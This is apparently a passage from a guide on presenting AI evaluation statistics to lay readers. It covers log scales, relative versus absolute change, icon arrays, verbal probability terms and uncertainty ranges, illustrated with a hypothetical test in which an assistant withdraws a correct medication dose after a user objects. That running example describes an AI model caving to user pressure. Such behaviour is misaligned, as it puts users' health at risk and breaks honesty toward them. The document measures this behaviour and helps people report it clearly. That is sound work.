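Anthropic had a good reason to use this logarithmic scale. The most common rate it reported is about 1 in 40 and the rarest severe potential is 1 in 6,000, so on an ordinary axis one bar would be 150 times as long as the other, and the shorter bar would be almost invisible. Researchers used to logarithms can read both bars on the logarithmic scale. For lay readers, Ancker and colleagues report strong evidence that a number line with a logarithmic scale makes chances seem larger and more worrying than "1 in X" does. The number lines in those studies also showed other risks for comparison, so it isn't clear how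 much of the effect came from the scale. A table of rates per 100,000 avoids the problem.

### "Halved" or "about 8 fewer per 1,000"

For version 2, "halved" is the relative change and "about 8 fewer per 1,000" is the absolute change.

Relative changes, such as "halved", are more persuasive than pairs of rates or absolute differences. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found 17 results on this comparison in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, and 14 showed that relative changes make people more willing to act. They rate this evidence as strong.

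There is weak evidence that people find it easier to pick the most effective of several treatments when they see relative reductions. This works only if the starting rates are the same. Suppose one fix halves a failure that occurs 16 times in 1,000, and another removes 80% of a failure that occurs twice in 1,000. The second fix sounds better, but the first prevents 8 failures per 1,000 and the second prevents fewer than 2.

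The direction of the comparison also matters, because a company can choose whichever percentage sounds better. Moving from version 1 to version 2 cuts withdrawals by 50%, but moving back raises them by 100%.

Absolute change has a weakness too, because "8 fewer per 1,000" could mean a fall from 9 to 1 or from 500 to 492. The safest choice is to give both rates: "Withdrawals fell from about 16 to about 8 in every 1,000 conversations in which the user objected." Giving both rates won't cancel the persuasive effect of adding "so the update halves them", because Benda and colleagues found that relative change has this effect even when other statistics appear next to it. That may be acceptable if the aim is to get people to install a free update. But a user who has to decide whether to keep checking doses needs to know about the roughly 8 failures per 1,000 that remain, and "halved" draws attention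 away from them.

If an update made things worse, the wording could also make the change seem less serious. There is moderate evidence that people worry less about a side effect when they see a baseline and an increase ("8 in 1,000, plus 8 more") than when they see two totals ("8 in 1,000" and "16 in 1,000").

Medical reports sometimes use the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take a drug for one of them to benefit. For the dose test, about 129 conversations would have to move from version 1 to version 2 to prevent one withdrawal. A notice to users can leave this number out, because the evidence is strong that the format makes people less willing to act than more familiar formats do, and in one study readers given it got fewer calculations right.

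### Failures or successes

"The assistant kept the correct dose in 984 of 1,000 conversations" and "the assistant withdrew the correct dose in 16 of 1,000 conversations" describe the same result, the first as a gain and the second as a loss. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence, consistent across all 11 results, that people think a good outcome is more likely when they read the chance of success. The evidence for bad outcomes is moderate. In four results, people thought a bad outcome was more likely when they read the chance of it happening, and in four, the framing made no difference.

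A gain frame, which reports only successes, can also hide an improvement. A rise in the success rate from 98.4% to 99.2% looks trivial, although the number of failures has halved. Perneger and Agoritsas found that people chose the better option more often when they saw the percentages who died than when they saw only the percentages who survived. Benda and colleagues rate this study as highly credible. Reports on AI failures should therefore give the failure numbers first. They can add the successes in the same sentence: "In about 16 of 1,000 conversations the assistant withdrew the correct dose, and in the other 984 it did not."

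There is moderate evidence that stories about people who had a side effect make it seem more common. Similarly, a notice that prints one alarming transcript beside the rate may lead readers to overestimate how often such conversations happen.

### Icon arrays, bar charts and tables

An icon array for the dose test would be a grid of 1,000 symbols with 16 coloured. This is a part-to-whole picture because it also shows the unaffected conversations. A row of 16 coloured symbols alone would be a numerator-only picture. The reviewers found strong evidence that numerator-only pictures make a chance seem larger and make people more willing to act. There is also weak evidence that adding a numerator-only picture to a written rate makes questions about the rate harder to answer.

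A part-to-whole array shown alone tends to make a chance look smaller than the number does. Adding an array to a rate doesn't change how large the rate seems, and the evidence for this is more consistent. It does help people calculate differences, so the number and the picture should be shown together. The coloured symbols should be in one block, because scattering them makes it harder to see which of two arrays has more of them, though it doesn't affect how large a chance seems.

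Choosing a symbol is harder for AI behaviour than for disease. Two highly credible results show that people remember an array of human figures better than one of plain blocks. But each symbol in the dose test stands for a conversation, so 16 coloured figures would wrongly suggest 16 affected users. Plain blocks or speech bubbles avoid this mistake. Showing clearly that the symbols count conversations, not users, seems worth a somewhat less memorable array, though nobody appears to have tested this tradeoff.

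Bar charts work well when rates are fairly large. Moderate evidence shows that people calculate more accurately with labelled bars than with bars or numbers alone, and they tend to prefer bars to icon arrays for showing differences. The same chance also looks larger in a bar chart. When rates are as low as those in the dose test, it is hard to choose a suitable axis. On a 10 cm axis from 0% to 100%, the two bars would be about 1.6 mm and 0.8 mm long. If the axis stops at 2%, the first bar fills more than three-quarters of it, and the chart becomes a numerator-only picture.

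Tables suit readers who need several exact numbers, as Hawley and colleagues showed, but they are worse at conveying the gist. Ancker and colleagues reported weak evidence that people find a number more easily in a table than in a sentence. Instructions on how to read a table may not help much. In one study, they improved answers about differences but made single numbers harder to find.

Companies that publish on a screen could animate these pictures or let users change them. The review team titled its commentary on this *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*. In one good study, people were better at choosing the lowest-risk treatment when they saw a static array and a rate than when they had to fill in a graphic themselves.

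### Rates too small to draw

The rates in Anthropic's study are too small for a grid of 1,000 symbols. A rate of 77 per 100,000 would fill less than one symbol, and 17 per 100,000 would fill about a sixth of one.

Small fractions of a symbol are hard to read. Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, randomly assigned 858 people, mostly parents, to see risks in one of seven formats. An array of ten figures shows 2 in 100 as a fifth of one figure. Asked whether 2 in 100 or 4 in 100 was larger, 15% of those who saw arrays of ten figures answered wrongly, compared with 2% of those who saw arrays of a hundred. Over four such comparisons, the 100-figure array did slightly better than the next format, with an average of 97.5% correct against 95.8%. Most participants (86%) had a university education, so differences might be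 larger among other readers.

A grid of 10,000 symbols could show Anthropic's three rates by colouring about 8, 5 and 2 of them. On a phone screen 7 cm wide, a square grid would leave 0.7 mm for each symbol. Researchers have tried something similar on paper, with sheets of typed dots, and found no difference between dots and numbers in how large the chance seemed. So there is little reason to give readers a grid that is so hard to see.

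For rates below about 1 in 1,000, a short table that uses the same denominator for every rate is usually enough. The denominator should be no larger than the comparison requires. In a small study, people remembered rates out of 100 or 1,000 better than rates out of 5,000 or 10,000, mostly because they forgot the larger denominators. A notice about one problem could give the rate as "about 8 in 10,000 conversations". A report comparing that problem with two others needs a denominator of 100,000, because rounding the rates to 8, 5 and 2 in 10,000 would make the first problem look four times as common as the last, when the ratio is closer to 4.6.

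### What rests on convention

Much of the usual advice comes from standards for patient decision aids, which are leaflets and websites that help patients choose between treatments. Fourteen experts wrote *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for people who design these aids. They thought a systematic review was not feasible, so they agreed on best practice from their own expertise and illustrated it with research findings. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker point out that the 2021 update was a narrative review of selected topics. Either method can leave out studies that contradict a recommendation.

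Designers have followed some of this advice closely. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 aids, of which 160 gave numbers: 153 used frequencies and seven used percentages alone. For a single rate, preferring frequencies is a convention. It does no harm, and readers may benefit from seeing the same form everywhere, but using percentages is also consistent with the evidence. The research does support keeping to one denominator, as 123 of the aids did.

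Only two of the aids used relative risk, and 157 used absolute risk. This choice rests partly on evidence, because experiments show that relative change persuades people more. It also rests on values, because whether a report should avoid persuading people depends on whether it is meant to inform a decision or to promote an action.

Less evidence supports the advice to state both failures and successes. Either frame alone can shift perceptions, but few studies have tested whether giving both removes the effect. Only 10 of the 198 aids described the same outcome both ways. Using 1,000 as the standard denominator is also a convention. It suits the dose test because 1.55% and 0.78% can then be rounded to whole numbers that are easy to subtract. A test with a failure rate of 20% would be just as clear out of 100.

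## Choosing words for probabilities

Writers often use a word such as "rare" instead of a number such as "16 in 1,000" because the word is shorter and looks easier to read. Readers then have to guess how often the behaviour happens, and their guesses vary widely.

### Sherman Kent's table of odds

In March 1951, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent and his colleagues reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

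Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings. They first listed 11 phrases and gave each its own odds, but these distinctions were finer than the evidence behind most intelligence estimates could support. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had only five phrases:

| Phrase | Approximate range of chances |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
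| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

They left "possible" out of the table and reserved it for events that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate. They also wanted analysts to stop writing phrases like "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility".

Some colleagues objected that the table gave language a false precision. Kent called them "poets" and thought them defeatist, but he conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss a meaning the writer has worked hard to define. He gave up on printing the table in every report. Around the same time, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

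Most rates of AI behaviour are too low for Kent's table to help. Its lowest band, "almost certainly not", only goes down to about 2%, so the dose test's 1.55% falls between that band and "impossible".

### What people think the words mean

In a typical mapping study, researchers show people a word, ask what percentage it stands for, and report the average and the spread. Some also ask for the lowest and highest percentages the word could mean. They can use these answers to draw a curve, called a membership function, that shows how well each percentage fits the word, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The point where the curves for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" cross is a natural boundary between the two. Other researchers give people a number and ask for a word that fits it.

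Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand these words in health, or whether they prefer them to numbers. The studies covered 145 terms, but few terms had enough data to pool. These are eight that did:

| Word | Pooled average | Range of study averages | Range of individual answers |
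|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Uncommon | 18% | 13–23% | 0–90% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | not reported |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Very common | 60% | 39–72% | 5–100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | not reported |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

Averages also differ between studies, so a few odd answers don't fully explain the spread. "Very common" averages only about one percentage point higher than "common", although the two averages come from different sets of studies. The severity of the outcome made a modest difference, with people reading "rare" as about 10% for a severe outcome and 14% for a mild one.

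Most readers probably understand that "common" means more likely than "rare", but they are much less likely to estimate the two probabilities correctly. Andreadis and colleagues conclude that there is no assurance that patients will see a "common" outcome as more likely than a "rare" one, which seems too strong. Someone answered 80% for "rare" and someone answered 10% for "common", but they were not necessarily the same person, and the average answers are almost 50 percentage points apart.

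The answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In a study by Graham and colleagues, women at breast cancer follow-up visits had to choose from a list of chances between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. For "rare", 58% chose 1 in 10,000, which is a thousandth of the pooled average. The reviewers left this study out of their averages because the list had no chances above 1 in 100. But asking for a percentage from 0 to 100 may also distort the answers, since few people would think of saying 0.05%. So the averages are good evidence that people disagree, but weaker evidence of what "rare" means to someone reading a leaflet.

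### The European drug-label scale

Experts can try to avoid this disagreement by defining the words themselves. Under a European Commission guideline for drug labels, a "very rare" side effect occurs in fewer than 0.01% of patients, a "rare" one in 0.01% to 0.1%, an "uncommon" one in 0.1% to 1%, a "common" one in 1% to 10%, and a "very common" one in more than 10%.

Lay people read these words as much larger chances. Their average estimate for "rare" was 10%, which is 100 times the top of its official band, and their average for "common" was 59%, about six times the top. In two large studies with 1,053 participants, an average of 70% gave a number outside the official band, and participants did worst on the terms for rarer events. Part of this could again be due to how people answer, because people who think in whole percentages can't give a number inside the band for "rare". But that doesn't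 explain the answers for "common", whose band contains ten whole percentages.

### The dose test on four published scales

Other fields have their own scales. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) sets out those of the European Food Safety Authority, NATO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. A writer finds the word for a rate by looking up the band that contains it. Version 1's rate of 1.55% is "common" on the drug-label scale because it lies between 1% and 10%. On the climate scale, it is "very unlikely" because it is below 10% but not below 1%.

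| Scale | Version 1 (1.55%) | Version 2 (0.78%) |
|---|---|---|
| European drug labels | Common (1–10%) | Uncommon (0.1–1%) |
| Climate panel | Very unlikely (0–10%) | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) |
| European food safety | Extremely unlikely (1–5%) | Almost impossible (0–1%) |
| NATO | Highly unlikely (below 10%) | Highly unlikely (below 10%) |

Each of these words is correct on its own scale, but the scales serve different purposes. A drug label describes how many of the people who take a medicine will have a side effect, and 1 in 65 is a lot of people. The climate scale describes how likely a particular outcome is, and 1.55% is a low chance. Both views make sense for AI behaviour, because a regulator may be thinking of the thousands of users who will argue with the assistant about a dose, while each user is thinking only of their own argument.

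A reader who sees only the word could be badly misled. Lay readers take "common" to mean 59% on average, which is 38 times the true rate for version 1. They take even "rare" to mean 10% on average, which is more than six times the true rate.

The word can also change while the behaviour stays the same. The interval for version 2 runs from 0.5% to 1.1%, so repeating the test could change the word from "uncommon" to "common". Changing the reference class has a larger effect. Under the assumptions used earlier, version 1's rate is 0.155% among all conversations about doses, which is "uncommon", but about 1.6 per million among all conversations, which is "very rare".

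OpenAI and Anthropic both described problems as rarer than the drug-label scale would. OpenAI called conversations with signs of suicidal planning and similar problems "extremely rare". On the drug-label scale, the 0.15% of weekly users it reported is "uncommon" and the 0.05% of messages is "rare". Anthropic wrote that severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions occurs "very rarely", but its three rates, from about 17 to 77 in 100,000 conversations, are all "rare" on that scale, where "very rare" means fewer than 10 in 100,000.

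Neither company said it was using the drug-label scale, and both also published the numbers. When readers have the numbers, the words mainly suggest how to feel about them, which readers can decide for themselves.

### Showing the number beside the word

An organisation that uses a scale can show readers what its words mean. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested ways of doing this with 924 people, just over half of them from Australia. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, they gave the lowest, best and highest percentages they thought the authors meant. One group saw only the words. The other groups could find the official range by clicking a link to a table, moving the mouse over the word, or reading it in brackets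 next to the word.

The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. On the US intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and the dose test's 1.55% would be "almost no chance". If someone answers 1% to 15% for "very unlikely", their range and the official one share 10 points (5 to 15) and together span 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

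| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Brackets in the text | 66% | 82% |

Only brackets made a substantial difference. Fewer than half of the people who had the link or the pop-up ever used it, and those who did had average overlaps of only 44% (link) and 49% (pop-up). A glossary on a separate page would probably help readers of an AI report just as little.

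The result for brackets is less impressive than it looks, because participants could get a perfect score by copying the two numbers. It shows that people notice a number in the text, but not whether they gained anything from the word beside it.

Wintle and colleagues also describe two studies by Budescu and colleagues, who tested the climate panel's terms. In one, people clicked on the link to the scale one time in eight, and putting the range in brackets after the word raised the average overlap from 19% to 34%. In the other, 21% of best estimates fell inside the official range when people saw only the word, 19% when they had a table and 30% when the range was in brackets. On average, participants took "unlikely" to mean 44%, when the panel means at most 33%, and "likely" to mean 54%, when the panel means at least 66%.

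The design of the climate scale may explain some of this confusion. Its bands overlap, so an outcome with a 5% chance is "very unlikely" but also "unlikely", which covers 0% to 33%. The studies also gave some ranges with only one end, such as "<33%". Harris and colleagues found that people's readings drifted less towards the middle when the text gave both ends, as in "0–33%".

### Phrases that point in opposite directions

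Two phrases can suggest similar probabilities and still lead readers to different conclusions. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, gave 481 people in the UK forecasts that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". People read the phrases as similar chances, 24% and 19% on average. But when asked to complete a flood forecast with a reason, 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood wouldn't happen, such as the area being far from the river. Only 20% of those who saw "a small possibility" did so, while the rest chose a reason why it might happen.

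Psychologists call this property directionality. A phrase can point away from an event even without a negative prefix. In another of the experiments, 86% of people who read "the likelihood is low" chose a reason why the flood might not happen. Direction also affected how people saw the speaker. 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was "a small possibility".

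A phrase's direction can also change decisions. Teigen describes an experiment about a patient considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all participants recommended the treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain", even though people took both phrases to mean a chance of 30% to 35%. Among those who saw only a number, 58% recommended it. In a computer game, players were less likely to evacuate if a landslide was "unlikely" than if it had "a small probability" of happening. But when Juanchich and colleagues asked 802 people how concerned they were about a warming forecast, the wording made no significant difference.

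For the dose test, a company could write "It is unlikely that the assistant will withdraw a correct dose" or "There is a small chance that the assistant will withdraw a correct dose". The second wording is better if the notice is meant to get people to check their doses, because "a small chance" will tend to make users think of reasons to check, while "unlikely" will tend to make them think of reasons to relax. With either wording, readers would probably overestimate the rate, because people in these experiments took similar phrases to mean 15% or more.

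Numbers can also draw attention to an outcome happening or not happening, though less consistently than words do. In the warming forecasts, a chance of 10–33% drew people's attention to the possibility that the outcome would happen, just as "a small probability" did. "The assistant withdrew the dose in 16 of 1,000 conversations" probably draws attention to the failures in a similar way, since it describes them rather than the conversations without them.

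### When an AI model chooses the word

AI models increasingly draft and summarise reports, so a model may choose the word used to describe a rate. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what percentage each of 11 phrases stands for and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people do and gave almost the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they tended to give higher numbers for the other phrases. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. For "likely" and "unlikely", the models' numbers averaged about five points higher across the two words. When a model writes "unlikely", readers may therefore imagine a smaller chance than the model takes the word to mean.

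Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four of the smaller models were off by more than 26 points on average, which is worse than the average error of 25 they would have had by answering 50 every time.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on a task closer to writing a report. The models were given the output of simulated forecasts and chose one of the climate panel's seven terms for each. GPT-5.4 always chose the same word for the same forecast, and its words were within 8 points of the experts' values on average. Most of the other models, many of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points. The errors tended to overstate the chance, though GPT-5.4's hardly did.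 All nine models did worse at choosing words for how uncertain a forecast was, a separate matter that the next section covers.

These two studies found biases in opposite directions. One compared models with ordinary readers and the other with an expert scale, and they mostly tested different models, so a company can't fix the problem with a single correction. We can also learn little from them about rates as low as those in the dose test, because the lowest chance that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used was 5%, and the list of 11 phrases didn't include "rare" or "common".

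Models also hedge their own answers with words like "probably", and these hedges are even harder to interpret. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, estimated which probability for each phrase best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were correct. They got 0.36 for "very likely", which people read as 0.85, and 0.68 for "almost certain", which people read as 0.92. The value for "likely" was zero, so some of these estimates are probably unstable. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, asked three small models the same questions repeatedly and found that how confident an answer sounded was almost unrelated to how consistent the model's answers were. Extra training improved the match considerably.

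Anyone who edits an AI-written summary should trace every probability word to a number in the full statement of the finding. If no number supports a word, the model may have added it for style, and the editor should delete it.

### Why use words at all

Words are quick to write and familiar to everyone. Teigen argues that they are also less pretentious, since a doctor who says that a patient "likely" has the flu doesn't claim to have calculated a 70% chance. Writers seem to value these advantages more than readers do. Andreadis and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 samples, most participants preferred numbers, alone or with words. This preference weakens when the probabilities are imprecise.

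A word can also give the gist to someone who would skip a number. "Likely" and "very likely" do this well enough, since most people place them in the upper part of the scale. Words work badly for rare failures, because a reader who takes "rare" to mean 10% misunderstands the risk.

Some people value words because they contain advice. In the migraine experiment, most participants read clear advice into both phrases, but they were divided about the number. Users of an AI model may well want advice, but a writer can give it openly, for example by writing "Check any dose that the assistant changes after you object." Readers can then recognise the advice and decide whether to follow it, which they can't do if it is hidden in the choice between "unlikely" and "a small chance".

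Words seem most justified when there is no number to report. Evaluators who investigate a single incident, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, can't calculate how likely it is to happen again, and an exact percentage would be misleading. Budescu and Wallsten have proposed that a statement should be only as precise as the knowledge behind it. Kent would have used "possible" on its own here, but readers attach odds to that word too. People in the health studies took it to mean 43% on average, and older research found that people split between values near zero and near 50%. It is safer to say that there is no estimate: "This happened once in testing. We cannot say how likely it is to happen again."

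If experts have a rough idea of the odds, they can give a range, such as 5% to 20%. Analysts sometimes resist this because they worry that numbers will look like measurements. A Canadian intelligence unit met this resistance when it began putting scores out of ten next to its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Barnes, who ran the trial from 2004 to 2011, reported that the analysts got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their own judgements.

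### A rule for pairing words and numbers

The evidence supports giving the number and its reference class first, and adding a word only if most readers would guess close to that number from the word alone. The word and the number should be in the same sentence, because people rarely follow a link to a definition.

A badly chosen word can mislead people even when the number is next to it. In a randomised trial by Knapp and colleagues, combining words with numbers made the risk of side effects seem higher. Another study, which Teigen cites, found that people rated complications affecting 2 in 1,000 patients as worse when the text called them "high risks" rather than "low risks".

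If an assistant gave in to the user in 70 of 100 conversations, "likely" would pass the test, because people read it as 72% on average. No word in the health review passes for the dose test's 1.55%. People read "common" as 59%, "uncommon" and "unlikely" as 18%, and "rare" as 10%. The notice should therefore leave the word out:

> The assistant withdrew a correct dose in about 16 of every 1,000 test conversations in which the user objected. If it changes a dose after you object, we recommend checking with a pharmacist.

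If a regulator or house style requires a word from an official scale, the writer should name the scale and give both ends of the range that the word covers: "About 16 in 1,000, which is 'common' on the European drug-label scale (10 to 100 in 1,000)."

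## Saying how sure the evaluators are

Readers can learn from "about 16 in 1,000" how often the assistant withdrew a correct dose, but not how good the evidence for that rate is. They can easily confuse the two. Someone who reads that evaluators have "low confidence" that an assistant gives dangerous advice may conclude that it rarely does, when the evaluators meant only that they hadn't tested the assistant well.

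The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* distinguishes direct uncertainty, which is about the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. An interval around the number expresses only direct uncertainty.

### A narrow interval on weak evidence

The interval for the dose test, 12 to 20 in 1,000, applies only to conversations like the scripted one, in which the user objected once. If real users usually object twice, and the assistant gives in to 3% of second objections, it would withdraw the dose in about 45 of every 1,000 conversations, more than twice the top of the interval. Running the same script ten times as often would narrow the interval but would not make the test more like real use.

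| Invented test | Cases | 95% interval, per 1,000 | Evidence about real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 scripted conversations | 62 | 12 to 20 | Weak |
| 40,000 scripted conversations | 620 | 14 to 17 | Weak |
| 400 real conversations, drawn at random from those in which a user objected to a correct dose | 6 | 7 to 32 | Stronger |

The test with the widest interval is the best guide to what happens to users. The dose test is good evidence for a narrower claim about how version 1 responds to this script, and we can be fairly sure of that claim because two pharmacists read every transcript. A judgement about quality therefore applies to a particular claim, not to a whole study, and the report has to name that claim.

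### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

US intelligence agencies' analytic standards forbid analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The likelihood describes the event, and the confidence level describes the sources and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst can write, "An attack is likely. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests on one source." If the analyst instead writes "we have low confidence that an attack is likely", it sounds as if an attack is unlikely.

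The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, on a separate scale from likelihood. This confidence depends partly on the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement, according to *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022). The AI models that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested were worse at choosing words for uncertainty than for likelihood, so a person should write or check this part of a report.

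Evaluations of AI often leave out both kinds of uncertainty. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of bias in hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. They show why this matters with a US rule of thumb, under which a tool is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. A tool that averages 85% passes, but if its results vary more from case to case, the chance of an unfair outcome can rise by more than 60% even if the average stays the same.

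Wilson and colleagues want evaluators to report the uncertainty around a result together with a strength-of-knowledge judgement of strong, moderate or weak. The judgement comes from risk science, where Flage and Aven proposed criteria for it in 2009. In their scheme, knowledge is strong when the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, and experts agree and understand the phenomenon well. The dose test would probably count as weak knowledge for the claim about real users, because it assumes that they behave like the script.

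Wilson and colleagues point out that a sound, open assessment with little data can be better work than one with more data and hidden assumptions, so "weak" here doesn't mean careless. They also propose an "AI Risk Report Card" to present such results to people outside research, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps them.

If the evaluators use their own judgement to give a range, such as 5 to 50 withdrawals per 1,000 real objections, the report must label it as a belief, or readers will take it for a 95% interval.

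### Six ways to express uncertainty

| Form | In the dose test | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric range | "16 in 1,000 (between 12 and 20)" | Sampling error |
| Margin of error | "16 in 1,000, plus or minus 4" | Sampling error |
| "About" | "about 16 in 1,000" | Unclear, perhaps only rounding |
| Verbal caveat | "There is some uncertainty: the figure could be higher or lower" | Unclear |
| Evidence grade | "Quality of evidence: low" | Quality of evidence |
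| List of what could change the estimate | "Real users may object more than once" | Quality of evidence, with reasons |

Most experiments on these forms ask whether they damage trust. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These are their average ratings on a seven-point scale:

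| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in its source, while the caveat lowered both. Pooled over the four experiments, the caveat reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and the range reduced it by 0.15. The caveat reduced trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, and the range reduced it by 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise enough to stop people from taking the admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

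In the later experiments, people who read "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000" found the number no more uncertain than people who saw the number alone. So "about 16 in 1,000" is a fair way to show rounding, but it doesn't disclose any uncertainty. In one experiment, "±99,000" lowered trust in the number, but the equivalent range beside the estimate did not. In the next experiment, neither lowered trust. A range also saves readers from having to calculate the upper and lower limits.

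Readers may not be able to tell a wide range from a narrow one. When the researchers halved or doubled the range, the number seemed just as uncertain. Context might help. For example, if a regulator's limit were 10 in 1,000, the report on version 1 could add that the whole range, from 12 to 20, is above it.

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a live article saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate: 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who then answered a short survey, those who had seen the range found the figure slightly more uncertain than those who had seen the bare number. Neither of the "estimated" versions significantly changed trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

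This result supports using ranges, because the setting was real. But the test didn't include the explicit caveat that had reduced trust online. The readers also already trusted the statisticians, rating them above 5 out of 7 on average. An AI company reporting on its own product may not start with as much trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern for COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people. A range may slightly lower trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

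### What an average of zero can hide

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies individually found no effect. The result was the same in the seven studies without major design flaws.

This is reassuring for a company that fears for its reputation. But an average near zero can also arise when effects cancel out, and they might do so in several places.

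How readers respond depends partly on the kind of uncertainty reported. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (0.12). *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* found no study in which disagreement had a positive effect. When graders disagree about AI behaviour, it may therefore be better to quantify the disagreement. If one of the two pharmacists had counted ten more withdrawals than the other, the report could say "62 to 72 cases, depending on the pharmacist" instead of "experts disagree".

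Readers also differ in how they react to uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected stated uncertainty to reduce trust more when the evidence fits what people already believe. That would make sense, since people don't welcome doubt about something they are sure of. However, Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not affect how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures.

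According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, admitting uncertainty may make a source seem both more honest and less competent to the same reader. A single question about trust could miss both changes.

The studies have limits that averaging their results can't fix. Some of the control texts, which were supposed to contain no uncertainty, did contain some. Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), a magazine's account of the meta-analysis, puts the number at 18 of 28, counting words such as "about" and "maybe". It adds that almost all the studies measured trust immediately after people read the text. The meta-analysis covers trust in the source, not whether people believed the number or acted on it.

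### What readers assume about the evidence

If a report doesn't grade its evidence, readers seem to assume that the evidence is good. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, showed 2,140 Americans an infographic on eye protection against COVID-19. In the second of two experiments, the infographic called the quality of the evidence "high", called it "low" or didn't mention it. Average trust in the information was 4.68 out of 7 with the "high" label, 4.48 with no label and 4.07 with the "low" label. Only the "low" label differed significantly from no label.

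People may instead start from a neutral view and react more strongly to bad news than to good. In either case, a company with weak evidence earns more trust by leaving the grade out, which is a reason to require one.

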